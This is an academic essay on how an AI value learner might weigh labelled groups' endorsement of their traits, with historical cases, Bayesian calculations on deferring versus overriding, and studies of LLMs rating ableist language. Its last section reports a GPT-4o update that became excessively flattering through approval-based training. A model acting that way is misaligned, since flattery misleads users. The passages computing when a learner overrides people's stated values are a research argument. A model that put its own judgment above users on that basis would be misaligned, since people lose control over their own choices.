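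The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015, and within days another company agreed to buy its maker, Sprout, for about a billion dollars. The following year, Loes Jaspers and colleagues pooled eight trials with about 5,900 women. Women taking flibanserin had on average half a satisfying sexual event more per month than women taking a placebo, and were more likely to feel dizzy or sleepy. Varga and colleagues cite two philosophical studies, one co-written by Anke Bueter, which argue that the industry improperly influenced the trials and the regulators' decisions on such drugs.

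The women who spoke for the campaign were probably telling the truth about their distress. But a company can skew testimony without anyone lying, by helping women who want the drug to be heard. Women who are content with little desire, or who tried the pill and stopped, have no sponsor. The campaign's testimony supported the claim that some women want treatment, but it was hardly evidence that this treatment works.

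Such funding is common. In a 2017 study of 104 of the largest American patient organisations, Matthew McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Susannah Rose and colleagues published a survey of a wider range of groups the same year, in which 67% had received industry money in the previous year and about 8% said they had felt pressure to adopt positions that suited a donor. The 8% figure offers only limited reassurance, because a company can fund groups that already agree with it.

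A better check is to compare funded groups with unfunded ones. In 2017 Dora Lin and colleagues did this with 158 organisations that had commented on draft American guidelines for cautious prescribing of opioids. Groups funded by opioid manufacturers opposed the guidelines more often than groups without industry funding. Anyone holding a hearing can make this comparison beforehand if speakers must name their funders. The FDA encourages speakers at its public hearings to do so but doesn't require it.

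### What would have changed the answer

In each of these four cases, some influence would have led people to say much the same thing whether or not it was true. A man whose church and marriage depended on his having changed would tend to say that he had. A facilitator who knew the answer would type it even if the other person couldn't read. Sprout had reason to promote women's demand for its pill however well the pill worked, and a starving patient may defend her thinness regardless of what she would have chosen when well. The checks that worked either removed this influence or were done on people who were free of it.

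The testimony that overturned verdicts usually went against the pressure on the speaker. John Fryer risked his career by speaking in 1972, whereas most of Spitzer's participants had already told their story to approving audiences. As prejudice declined, more gay people endorsed their orientation and fewer claimed to have changed it. Exodus closed in 2013, a year after its president said that almost nobody he had met there had changed orientation.

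People have suffered for false beliefs too, so suffering for a belief doesn't prove it true. The successful campaigns also had interests and secrets, as the undisclosed sponsorship of the 1974 letter to psychiatrists shows. The gay activists' case survived the disclosure because it also rested on Hooker's blind ratings, which the letter's sponsor could not have altered.

A psychiatrist in 1965 might have used the same reasoning against his gay patients, but his only sign of a distorting influence was their disagreement with him. Wheeler had independent evidence in the mismatched pictures, and doctors who treat anorexia have it in the patient's weight. But even they can be unsure about an individual patient. Of the 46 patients in Guarda's study who had denied needing to be in hospital, 26 still denied it after two weeks, and nobody could yet tell which of them would change their minds.

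## How much weight a value learner should give endorsement

Doctors who treat anorexia have to decide what to do about a patient who still denies needing hospital treatment. A value learner would face decisions like this about far more people, often without any sign as informative as a patient's weight, so it needs a rule for how much an endorsement counts. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result that many planner-reward pairs can explain the same behaviour, which means that observing behaviour can't supply the rule.

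### Swords, phones and stated regret

Stuart Armstrong proposed that a value learner start with regret. People often say that something turned out differently from what they wanted, and the learner could simply assume that such statements are true.

In Armstrong's example, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone as a gift. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. He had no control over the gift, so only his words bear on what he wanted. They suggest he wanted the sword, but he might say them for some other reason. Armstrong allows two planners, a rational one and an anti-rational one that always achieves the opposite of what the man wants. Either planner fits his behaviour, and so does either preference between the gifts.

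If we assume that stated regret is accurate, the man must prefer the sword. He could still be a rational man who means to tell the truth, or an anti-rational man who means to lie and fails. To tell which, the learner can watch what he does when he can affect the outcome. If he tries to get the sword and later says he wanted it, he is probably rational. A planner could be good at getting swords and bad at talking about them, but it would be more complicated, and over many repetitions the learner would favor the simpler account. So a preference for simple explanations, which fails by itself, becomes useful once the learner has an assumption about speech.

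The assumption is often false. A man who receives the phone from a formal aunt he loves will say he is delighted with it whatever he thinks. The learner would need a long list of exceptions, and with an assumption that complicated, simplicity no longer helps much to separate values from errors. Armstrong suggested asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, an approach that extends easily to treating people's answers in general as evidence of their values.

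He also gave the main objection, which is that people lie, flatter themselves and misunderstand their own motives. A designer could train the learner on examples of unreliable statements, but someone has to label the examples, and the labels are statements too. If speakers label their own statements, unreliable people vouch for themselves. If other people label them, the learner judges speakers according to the labelers' biases, much as psychiatrists in 1960 judged the testimony of gay men according to their own biases.

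Armstrong thought that people's judgments of bias depend on what they consider relevant. If hearing a random number changes what someone will pay for a product, nearly everyone calls that a bias. If an insult from the seller changes it, the reaction seems partly reasonable, and if the seller is going to broadcast the insult, it seems entirely reasonable. The change in behaviour is the same in all three cases. Armstrong therefore wanted to teach a machine to recognise the emotions and personal stories that people care about before it interpreted their answers, though someone would still have to choose which emotions and stories to teach it.

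In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong counts something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. A smoker's craving is therefore an error if he disowns it. But an addict may sincerely want to stay addicted, even though he would have rejected addiction before he started. The machine could also influence the answers by choosing the questions, so Armstrong suggests using data it could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* objects that people's views about how to reason are themselves unreliable, and that people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. If so, asking people to judge their own judgments may make matters worse.

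The objection shows that no statement can guarantee its own reliability, but a value learner can still give statements some weight without treating them as final.

### From one endorsement to four

Suppose doctors diagnose a group of people who avoid company with a disorder, and a value learner has to work out whether these people value solitude or are making a mistake. Assume the answer is the same for all of them, and that their behaviour fits both explanations equally well. The learner starts with a 10% probability that they value solitude. People have a 90% chance of endorsing a trait if they value it and a 30% chance if it is a mistake.

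Imagine 1,000 traits like this, of which 100 are values and 900 are mistakes. If the learner asks one person about each, it will hear about 90 endorsements of values and 270 endorsements of mistakes. One endorsement therefore raises the probability of a value to 90 out of 360, or 25%. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after an endorsement = odds before × (probability of endorsing a value ÷ probability of endorsing a mistake)

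The odds begin at 1 to 9, and each endorsement triples them. Four people who answer independently bring them to 81 to 9, a probability of 90%.

The four may not be independent, though. They could belong to the same online group, or one company could have recruited them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared source would make all four endorse the trait whatever the truth. The probability of hearing four endorsements is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.72, if the trait is a value, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.21, if it is a mistake. Together, the four endorsements multiply the odds by 3.5 instead of 81.

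| What the learner hears | Probability of a value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One endorsement | 25% |
| Four independent endorsements | 90% |
| Four endorsements, 20% chance of a shared source | 28% |
| Ten endorsements, 20% chance of a shared source | 21% |
| Three endorsements and one disowning, 20% chance of a shared source | 30% |
| Any number of endorsements, if the condition makes people endorse it regardless | 10% |

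Ten unanimous endorsements are weaker evidence than four, because even when a trait is a real value, one person in ten fails to endorse it. Perfect agreement among ten people therefore suggests that something other than the truth produced it. A group of four with one dissenter is likewise slightly more convincing than a unanimous group of four, assuming that a shared source would leave no dissenters, which oversimplifies real campaigns. Finding out where the testimony came from helps more than collecting more of it. If the learner could reduce the chance of a shared source from 20% to 5%, the original four endorsements would give a 56% probability that the trait is a real value.

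The last row covers conditions that make people endorse them, as starvation may in anorexia. If people endorse the trait with probability 0.9 whether or not they really value it, the learner can infer nothing from their endorsement. Even if the learner is only 80% sure that the condition has this effect, no number of endorsements can raise the probability that people really value the trait above about 12%. To go higher, the learner would need other evidence that the condition leaves people's judgment intact.

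The same method shows why disowning is weak evidence when people face stigma. Suppose everyone who doesn't endorse a trait disowns it. Without stigma, people disown a value with probability 0.1 and a mistake with probability 0.7, so one disowning reduces the learner's probability that the trait is a value from 10% to 1.6%. If stigma raises the chances of disowning to 0.8 and 0.95, one disowning reduces the 10% only to 8.6%, because nearly everyone would disown the trait either way. But an endorsement raises it to 31%, more than it would without stigma. John Fryer's testimony in 1972 deserved extra weight for this reason.

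### When to defer at 28%

A learner that thinks a trait is 28% likely to be a value also thinks it is probably a mistake. Whether it should defer to the person depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Overriding a real value harms the person, and so does deferring to a mistake. The learner should defer when

probability of a value × harm of overriding a value > probability of a mistake × harm of deferring to a mistake

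If there is a 28% chance that a person's endorsement reflects a real value, the learner should defer when overriding a real value is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as deferring to a mistake. Suppose it is three times as harmful, and count the harm of deferring to a mistake as 1. The expected harm is then 0.72 from deferring and 0.84 from overriding, so the learner should defer. With anorexia, deferring to a mistake may be the more harmful error, because a patient can die. If it were ten times as harmful as overriding a real value, the learner should override unless it was at least 91% sure that the patient's wish to stay thin was a real value.

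If it has time, the learner should check the source of the testimony before deferring or overriding. After four endorsements, the probability that they came from a shared source is 77%. If the learner finds a shared source, the probability of a value drops back to 10%, and it can override with an expected harm of 0.3. If it finds no shared source, the probability rises to 90%, and it can defer with an expected harm of 0.1. Checking therefore reduces the expected harm from 0.72 to about 0.25, a difference of nearly half the harm of deferring to a mistake.

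The starting figure of 10% is a guess. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems must represent their uncertainty if they are to defer to people, and that they should use sets of probabilities where they lack the information for a single one. If the starting figure could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the four endorsements with a possible shared source raise it to between 16% and 47%. Throughout that range, a learner should defer if overriding a value is six times as harmful as deferring to a mistake, and override if the two are equally harmful. If overriding is three times as harmful, the right choice depends on where in the range the true figure is, and the learner should look for a step it can undo.

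Someone must also decide how harmful each error is. A doctor who thinks solitude is a miserable way to live will see little harm in overriding Ruth's wish for it, so the original verdict can still influence the result through the estimate of harm, even if the learner handles her testimony perfectly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to say what it means for a person to flourish, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates without choosing among them. People with the trait should at least have a say in how harmful overriding it is judged to be, since they would bear that harm.

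There are two further reasons to weigh the harm of overriding endorsement heavily. A widely used learner would repeat its error with everyone who had the trait, whereas a psychiatrist who misjudges one patient harms only that patient. And if the learner succeeded in removing the trait, soon nobody would be left whose life could show the error. The learner can often avoid the choice by handing the decision back to the person, as chatbots do in the replies that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classes as redirecting users to their own values.

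### The three views in numbers

Someone who thinks the labelled person's own word should decide may believe that people hardly ever endorse their mistakes. If they did so only one time in a hundred, a single endorsement would raise the probability from 10% to 91%. The argument from access supports a figure like this for Ruth's enjoyment of a quiet evening, but not for her theory of why she prefers it.

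Alternatively, they could mean that overriding people is so wrong that the probability hardly matters. If overriding them is more than nine times as harmful as deferring to a mistake, the learner should defer at a probability of 10%, before hearing any testimony. This is closer to the position of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which defends disabled people's right to make mistakes. On this view, testimony is unimportant as evidence, though the learner still has to know what the person has decided.

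People who prefer outside criteria mostly doubt that endorsement separates values from mistakes. Evidence that a dysfunction causes the voice a woman hears bears on this only if the dysfunction would also make her endorse the voice whatever it did to her life. A psychiatrist in 1960 who thought gay men's contentment was part of their illness was in effect giving endorsement a probability of 0.9 whether it reflected a value or a mistake. No amount of testimony could then have changed his mind, though another kind of evidence, such as Evelyn Hooker's blind ratings, could have.

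Researchers who want to test testimony jointly would treat 0.9 and 0.3 as quantities to measure. They could accept the psychiatrists' low starting figure and the patients' high estimate of the harm in being overridden, provided both sides agreed in advance on how to find the remaining values.

### Where the likelihoods could come from

To measure how often people endorse mistakes, researchers need cases where they can recognise a mistake without relying on the endorsement. This is easy when everyone agrees on the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes an earlier study that estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. No assumption about whether a person wants to be alone on Fridays would be as safe.

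Blind comparisons can replace some of that missing agreement. Judges who don't know a person's diagnosis or what she says about it could rate how well she is doing. Researchers could then compare how often people endorse a trait when they are rated as doing well and when they are not. The comparison is only as reliable as the ratings, and a person may value a trait that makes her life harder.

Predictions are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. If people who avoid company are right that they like solitude, they should be no lonelier than others and should choose to be alone even when nobody would judge them for going out. Researchers could compare the forecasts of people who avoid company with those of clinicians. Even testimony from acutely ill people can pass such a test, as the early complaints of detained patients in England did.

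Later endorsement is the most direct evidence, and several recent proposals rely on it. *RLHS* (2025) criticises the usual practice of training AI systems on people's immediate ratings. A person who rates advice before acting on it is predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself may have distorted that prediction. *RLHS* instead shows people a simulation of the consequences before asking for their rating, and argues from theory that hindsight generally reduces the error. But the simulation can contain its designers' assumptions. For example, one based on psychiatric opinion in 1960 might have shown a gay man contentedly married to a woman.

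Evidence from real consequences would be more convincing. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgment at the time and another after they have seen what followed. Many such pairs would show how often people still endorse something after seeing its consequences, which is close to the figure the learner needs.

The timing of the question also matters. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes later approval a formal constraint. A person's dissatisfaction with a whole course of events, judged by their preferences at a final time T, must stay within a set tolerance. The paper acknowledges that deciding how to elicit this judgment is a normative commitment. The choice of T is also a normative commitment. Approval of detention declined over time in the Irish study of involuntary patients, so the same policy could meet an approval requirement at first and fail it a year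 later.

People also disown things by stepping in to stop them. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learns from when and how people correct a robot, without assuming the corrections are ideal. What people tolerated just before a correction helped forecast when they would intervene, and what they did afterwards helped reveal their goals. The method also worked for people whose data was not used in training, although nobody has yet used the learned values to control a robot. The method still relies on the normative assumption that people move towards what they value when they correct something. That assumption would fail for an autistic person who hides her traits in company, because she corrects her behaviour all day to suit other people.

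Even sincere answers may contain little information if a question is hard to judge. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a choice between two options as a measurement that gets weaker as people pay less attention. If people split evenly, the options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing proves that a learner generally can't use choices alone to separate what people value from how closely they attended and what they pick by default. When attention halves, the learner needs about four times as many answers to tell which option is better. In data from a perceptual task, response times gave information about the size of the difference that wasn't in the answers. Judging whether one values a lifelong trait is much harder than making most of these choices.

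### Reversals people remember

A learner could also try to estimate its starting figure from history by counting how often groups that contested a verdict turned out to be right, but the count would probably be too high because people remember successful challenges better than failed ones. Homosexuality is the best-known disputed diagnosis largely because psychiatrists withdrew it, and few people write books about failed campaigns to abolish a sound diagnosis.

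Histories can greatly exaggerate how often labelled groups were right. Suppose these groups contested 100 verdicts and were right in 20 cases. Historians later cover 18 of those 20 cases, but only 4 of the other 80. A learner trained on the histories would find that the groups were right in 18 of 22 cases, or 82%, although the true figure is 20%.

The opposite bias arises when a verdict is wrong but still in force, because a learner that relies on current opinion will count the people who contest it as mistaken. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Researchers could reduce the bias towards remembered cases by starting from an old list, such as all the diagnoses in the American manual of 1968, and following every one that patients contested. They would still need a way to judge who was right without simply adopting the profession's present view.

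### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists have argued about a similar standard for public policy. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended nudges such as reminders, warnings and default options, which steer people while leaving them free to choose. They wanted these to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. Some people know what they want and need help getting it, like a heart patient who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his pills. Others struggle with self-control, like a smoker who wants to quit and finally does so after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. The "as judged by themselves" standard works well for both, because they approve of the nudge before and after it. But some people have no settled preference beforehand. Mary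 is happy with a cheap health plan if her employer enrols her in it, and would have been just as happy with an expensive one. Thomas will have an operation if his doctor stresses the risks of refusing it, and will refuse if the doctor stresses the risks of having it.

Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't settle the choice between Mary's two plans, and that someone must examine her welfare directly. He thinks it still rules out anything she would dislike afterwards. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, replies that Thomas's approval may not last even until the operation. Shortly before it, he might read a website that describes the risks differently and wish he had refused. Both judgments are his own, so applying the standard requires deciding which one counts.

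They also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some problem with it. Sugden points out that the question first told them that many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He would rather look at who accepts a restriction when offered one. When a British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online customers a button to lock themselves out of their accounts, they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about one customer in 900, but most customers may have had no gambling problem. People who press the button have at least given something up to disown their gambling, which is better evidence than agreeing with a survey.

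Sugden's deeper objection is that the preferences the standard is meant to identify may not exist. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong. Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might have no reason to rank one above the other. They object to the idea that each of us has an inner rational agent whose complete preferences are hidden by psychological errors.

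*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result for attempts to recover people's true preferences, so the economists' problem looks much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. The paper distinguishes theories that require true preferences to stay the same in every context from theories that rely on the consumer's own authority.

The calculation about solitude assumes that Ruth either values quiet evenings or is mistaken about them. If Sugden is right, she may instead have no settled preference and be happy with whatever habit she falls into. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* likewise holds that AI systems must allow for gaps in people's preferences. A learner that ignored this possibility could change Ruth's habits, hear that she was pleased and wrongly conclude that it had corrected a mistake.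 Sunstein himself mentions an extreme case of induced approval, the last line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a broken man loves Big Brother.

One way to detect a settled preference is to ask about it in several contexts. Thomas's view of his operation changes with the doctor's wording. Many gay men stood by their orientation both among friends and in front of psychiatrists who called it an illness, so the wording of a question is unlikely to have created their preference. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) proposes that regulators begin with a working presumption in favour of people's choices. For a learner, that would mean treating overriding a person's choice as fairly harmful and requiring evidence of a particular error before doing so.

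### Rules people accept and then break

Economists usually decide that a choice is a mistake because it breaks a rule of rational choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they agreed. Their subjects were 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and the experiment went as follows:

1. Subjects decided whether they wanted certain rules to govern their choices between gambles. If they accepted a rule, the experimenters could use it to choose for them, with real money at stake.
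2. They made 33 choices between gambles, many of which tempted people to break the rules.
3. The experimenters showed them each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

One of the rules was that adding an option should not change how a person ranks the others. *Learning (meta-)preferences* illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, heard there was also cherry, and said he would have the blueberry in that case. The rule has sensible exceptions. For example, a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake will choose a different slice if someone removes the largest.

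About 85% of subjects accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted a rule that said the opposite, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. But those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. (In the other 3%, they did both or were still inconsistent.)

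The experiment matters for value learning because it lets people decide for themselves what counts as a mistake. The experimenter supplies the rules and points out the conflicts, but subjects can say when they think a rule is wrong. The 37% figure is hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that tiredness played a part, since subjects left more conflicts alone towards the end, though in the main experiment this difference could be due to chance.

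The result holds for fewer rules than the average suggests. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more likely to correct their choices to fit the rule than its opposite in only two cases, the rule about added options and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other four rules showed no reliable difference, but that doesn't prove that people reject them. For example, subjects changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule that they should choose the same way each time, but too few accepted its opposite for the comparison to be informative.

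Other evidence suggests that many people break rules about mixing gambles on purpose. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept breaking one such rule after reading the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Humphrey and Kruse's method, which confronts people directly, with that of Nielsen and Rehbeck, who get people to accept a rule in the abstract before showing them their choices. A learner that used only one method might mistake that method's effects for the person's values.

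Bayle and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about added options. People who broke the rule after accepting it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real but much smaller than in the laboratory.

These experiments provide a rare measurement of how well endorsement separates good rules from bad ones. In the laboratory, 83% of subjects accepted the rule about added options and 12% accepted its opposite. If we treat the opposite as a rule nobody should want, one acceptance would raise the probability that a rule is good from 10% to 43%. Online, where subjects were probably less attentive, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so one acceptance would raise the same 10% only to 15%. A learner that measured how informative endorsement is among careful students and applied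 the result to everyone would give many endorsements far too much weight.

A learner could adapt the method to Ruth by asking whether she accepts the rule that she shouldn't refuse an invitation just because she feels afraid at that moment. If she does, it could show her the evenings on which she seems to have broken the rule. If she then decided to accept the next invitation, she would be calling her refusals mistakes by her own standard. She might instead reply that she was never afraid, or that she would rather drop the rule. The method can't help with someone whose condition affects her judgment of the rule as well as her choices, as starvation might. And if Ruth leaves the conflict unresolved, as the subjects did in 37% of cases, the learner should let her stay at home, since she will lose little by missing one more evening and her colleagues will probably ask again.

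## How present AI systems treat the judgments of labelled groups

Developers train today's chatbots and content filters partly on people's labels, such as which of two answers is better or whether a comment is offensive, and grade them against more labels. The systems don't calculate how far to trust an endorsement, so how much a labelled group's testimony counts depends largely on who supplies those labels. Researchers can see some of the effect by asking models and members of a group to judge the same material, as several recent studies have done with ableism (prejudice or discrimination against disabled people).

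### Rating ableist comments

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 comments, mostly from social media. They classed 175 as ableist, drawing on posts and research in which disabled people had objected to such remarks, and 25 as not ableist. They asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity and ableism, from 1 to 10. Four language models rated all 200. The average ratings were:

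| | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments | Toxicity of ableist comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 7.07 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 6.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 6.28 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 5.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 6.91 |

Claude rated the ableist comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did, and Gemini rated them as significantly less ableist. Claude and Llama also rated the other comments too high for ableism. In one of these, a commenter pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people gave it 1.33 for ableism, but Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6, so a website that relied on either model might delete a complaint about an insult.

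Claude rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did, but less toxic. Disabled people gave almost equal ratings for ableism and toxicity. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because Phutane and colleagues defined both words for the human participants but not for the models. The toxicity filters that many websites use did much worse, giving average scores of about 4 or lower to comments that disabled people rated at 7.07.

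A model's average rating can also be a poor guide to how well it agrees with people about particular comments. Of the four models, Gemini gave toxicity ratings furthest below disabled people's, but its ranking of the ableist comments was closest to theirs (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect, against 0.36 for GPT-4). Raising all of Gemini's scores could therefore correct much of its error, which wouldn't work for GPT-4.

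Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations and often found them generic, clinical or judgmental. A model can also be harsher on a group's behalf than some of its members would be. Gemini called a prayer that God would take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought that people who say such things just don't realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently.

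More than half of the disabled participants reported psychological disorders and only 15% were deaf or hard of hearing, so hearing people may have supplied most of the ratings for a comment about deafness. On average, only six or seven disabled participants rated each comment.

### Whose answer is correct

To grade a model, researchers have to decide whose labels to treat as correct. In *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled 2,400 sentences from Reddit as ableist towards autistic people or not. Three students labelled each sentence, and the majority's label counted as correct.

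Before labelling the sentences, the students attended an orientation that linked the medical view of autism to Nazi eugenics and introduced the idea of neurodiversity. Those who finished labelling soon afterwards agreed more with the others. Rizvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the orientation mattered, and it probably did. But agreement among people who had the same briefing is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their judgments independently. A mother who wants a cure for her son's profound autism might label many of the sentences differently.

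Four small language models agreed poorly with the students about which sentences were ableist. One model, Llama 3, marked as ableist 42 sentences that the students had unanimously judged not ableist, and 29 of these came from discussions within the autistic community. In one example, the writer was rejecting an organisation's view that autistic people are broken. The models seem to have reacted to the negative words.

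Training on the students' labels raised the score of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 0.43 to 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The second score may overstate BERT's accuracy, since nine-tenths of the sentences were not ableist, and Rizvi and colleagues still warn of false alarms. Even so, the result suggests that a fairly simple model can learn a group of annotators' judgments from their labels, and BERT would presumably have learned the mother's labels too.

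Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, then asked which annotators the models resembled. They gave annotators a 50-point questionnaire on autistic traits, and classed those who scored 38 or more as autistic and those who scored 14 to 19 as non-autistic. They also measured bias against autistic people with a survey and a reaction-time test. They built test sets of 284 sentences representing autistic, non-autistic, accepting and biased views, using sentences on which annotators of one kind fully agreed. They prompted small versions of Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3 and DeepSeek to answer as each kind of annotator, and in some runs included that kind's labels as examples.

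The models generally matched the labels of biased annotators more closely than those of autistic or accepting annotators. They still classified text calling autism a "deficit" or "illness" as harmless, even after being given 58 examples in which people had labelled such text anti-autistic. They also labelled "aspie", a slang word for someone with Asperger's syndrome, as ableist when people used it about themselves.

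"Autistic" here means a high questionnaire score, which is not a diagnosis. The annotators as a whole were notably accepting of autistic people, so the "biased" ones may only have been less accepting than their fellow students. The comparison also uses standardised scores, which show how each model compares with the others but not how large the gap is in practice.

### When disabled readers preferred GPT-4o

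In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters. Then 110 people with the disabilities in question marked the ableist phrases, explained what was wrong and rewrote the sentences. All had degrees and some training in diversity or disability. The participants often disagreed with one another, but the researchers combined their notes into one set for each story. GPT-4o produced its own set.

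Just over 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets, believing that both came from an AI. Their average agreement was 72.3% for both sets. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's set, 23.4% preferred the human one, and 32.7% had no preference.

This preference is weaker evidence for AI judgment than it looks. GPT-4o drafted the summaries of the human notes, and the researchers then edited them line by line. The researchers had also told the human annotators to write objectively, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal examples. These instructions removed the warmth and personal experience that disabled people in Phutane and colleagues' study had wanted more of. GPT-4o's analysis of each story was in bullet points and the human analysis was in essay-like prose, so readers may have been choosing a format. The preference is still useful to anyone designing a writing tool, because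 both the tool's style and its verdicts affect disabled readers.

None of these three teams directly tested whether models defer to a group. A model can agree with disabled people because it learned from them or because both recognise an obvious insult. To test deference, researchers could give a model a disputed comment, tell it what several disabled people think, and see whether it changes its rating more than it does when told the views of equally confident outsiders. Rizvi and colleagues came closest by supplying autistic annotators' labels as examples, which had little effect. Disabled people can also judge how a remark affects them better than they can judge what the speaker intended, and a rating of ableism can depend on both.

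These teams compared people with language models released in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models may not score as low, but someone still has to decide which labels are correct.

### Averages, juries and small groups

Majority voting can erase a minority's judgments even when every annotator is careful. In Rizvi and colleagues' Reddit study, three of the nine students labelled each sentence. The students applied the label "ableist" 1,023 times, but only 242 sentences received it from a majority. Those sentences account for at most 726 of the labels, so on at least 297 other sentences, one student saw ableism and the final label was "not ableist". Rizvi and colleagues released the individual labels, so others can recover these judgments. Smith and colleagues used a much more inclusive rule. They included a phrase in the combined notes if two of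 the 15 to 18 people who had read the story objected to it for a similar reason.

An autistic man might ask a chatbot how to stop rocking in meetings. One possible reply gives tips for sitting still, and another asks whether rocking helps him and suggests explaining it to colleagues. The developer might show both replies to 95 non-autistic raters and 5 autistic ones. If 57 of the non-autistic raters preferred the tips, and the other 38 and all 5 autistic raters preferred the second reply, the tips would win by 57 to 43. A model trained to follow the majority would then give tips to every autistic person who asked. Adding more raters would not change the result if the proportions stayed the same.

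One remedy is to choose the raters. Phutane and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and co-authors in which special pools of African American or queer raters improved a model's results. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a more flexible method called jury learning, which works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment, from that person's past labels and background.
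2. Whoever runs the system decides who should sit on the jury, for example six autistic and six non-autistic people.
3. The system repeatedly draws juries of that kind from the annotators, predicts each member's label and combines the predictions into a verdict.

Letting content moderators and other practitioners choose the juries changed 14% of the verdicts in a study by Gordon and colleagues. In the rocking example, a jury split evenly between autistic and non-autistic people would be expected to prefer the question by about eight to four. The method makes the choice of judges visible, so people can argue about it. But the jurors are predictions, and they will be least accurate for groups with few annotators. The operator must also decide which autistic people to include, and nobody can predict the labels of people who have never been able to give any.

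In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues applied similar ideas to chatbots and distinguished three aims. A model could present the full range of reasonable answers, take on a particular group's perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. The third aim would do little to help the man who asks about rocking, because autistic people are a small part of the population. The first two would let him see the answer that most autistic raters preferred.

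The same year, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning separate preferences for different groups of raters and then training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This protects small groups, but it equally protects any cluster of raters, including one with preferences like those of pro-anorexia website members.

Raters can also express only the preferences that the available answers allow. If both replies in the example had been tips for sitting still, the autistic raters could not have shown that they wanted something else. In 2025 Lily Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models, and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers.

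Developers and researchers increasingly use models to judge other models' answers, which can leave the labelled group out of the judging altogether. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility and measured how many of nine kinds of disability each answer mentioned. The models covered vision, hearing and mobility well but rarely mentioned speech. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, helped to grade the answers and scored highest, with 64% coverage. Disabled people might have graded the answers differently, since an answer can mention every kind of disability without being useful to someone who has one.

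### Chatbots that affirm delusions

Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it accept what people say too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

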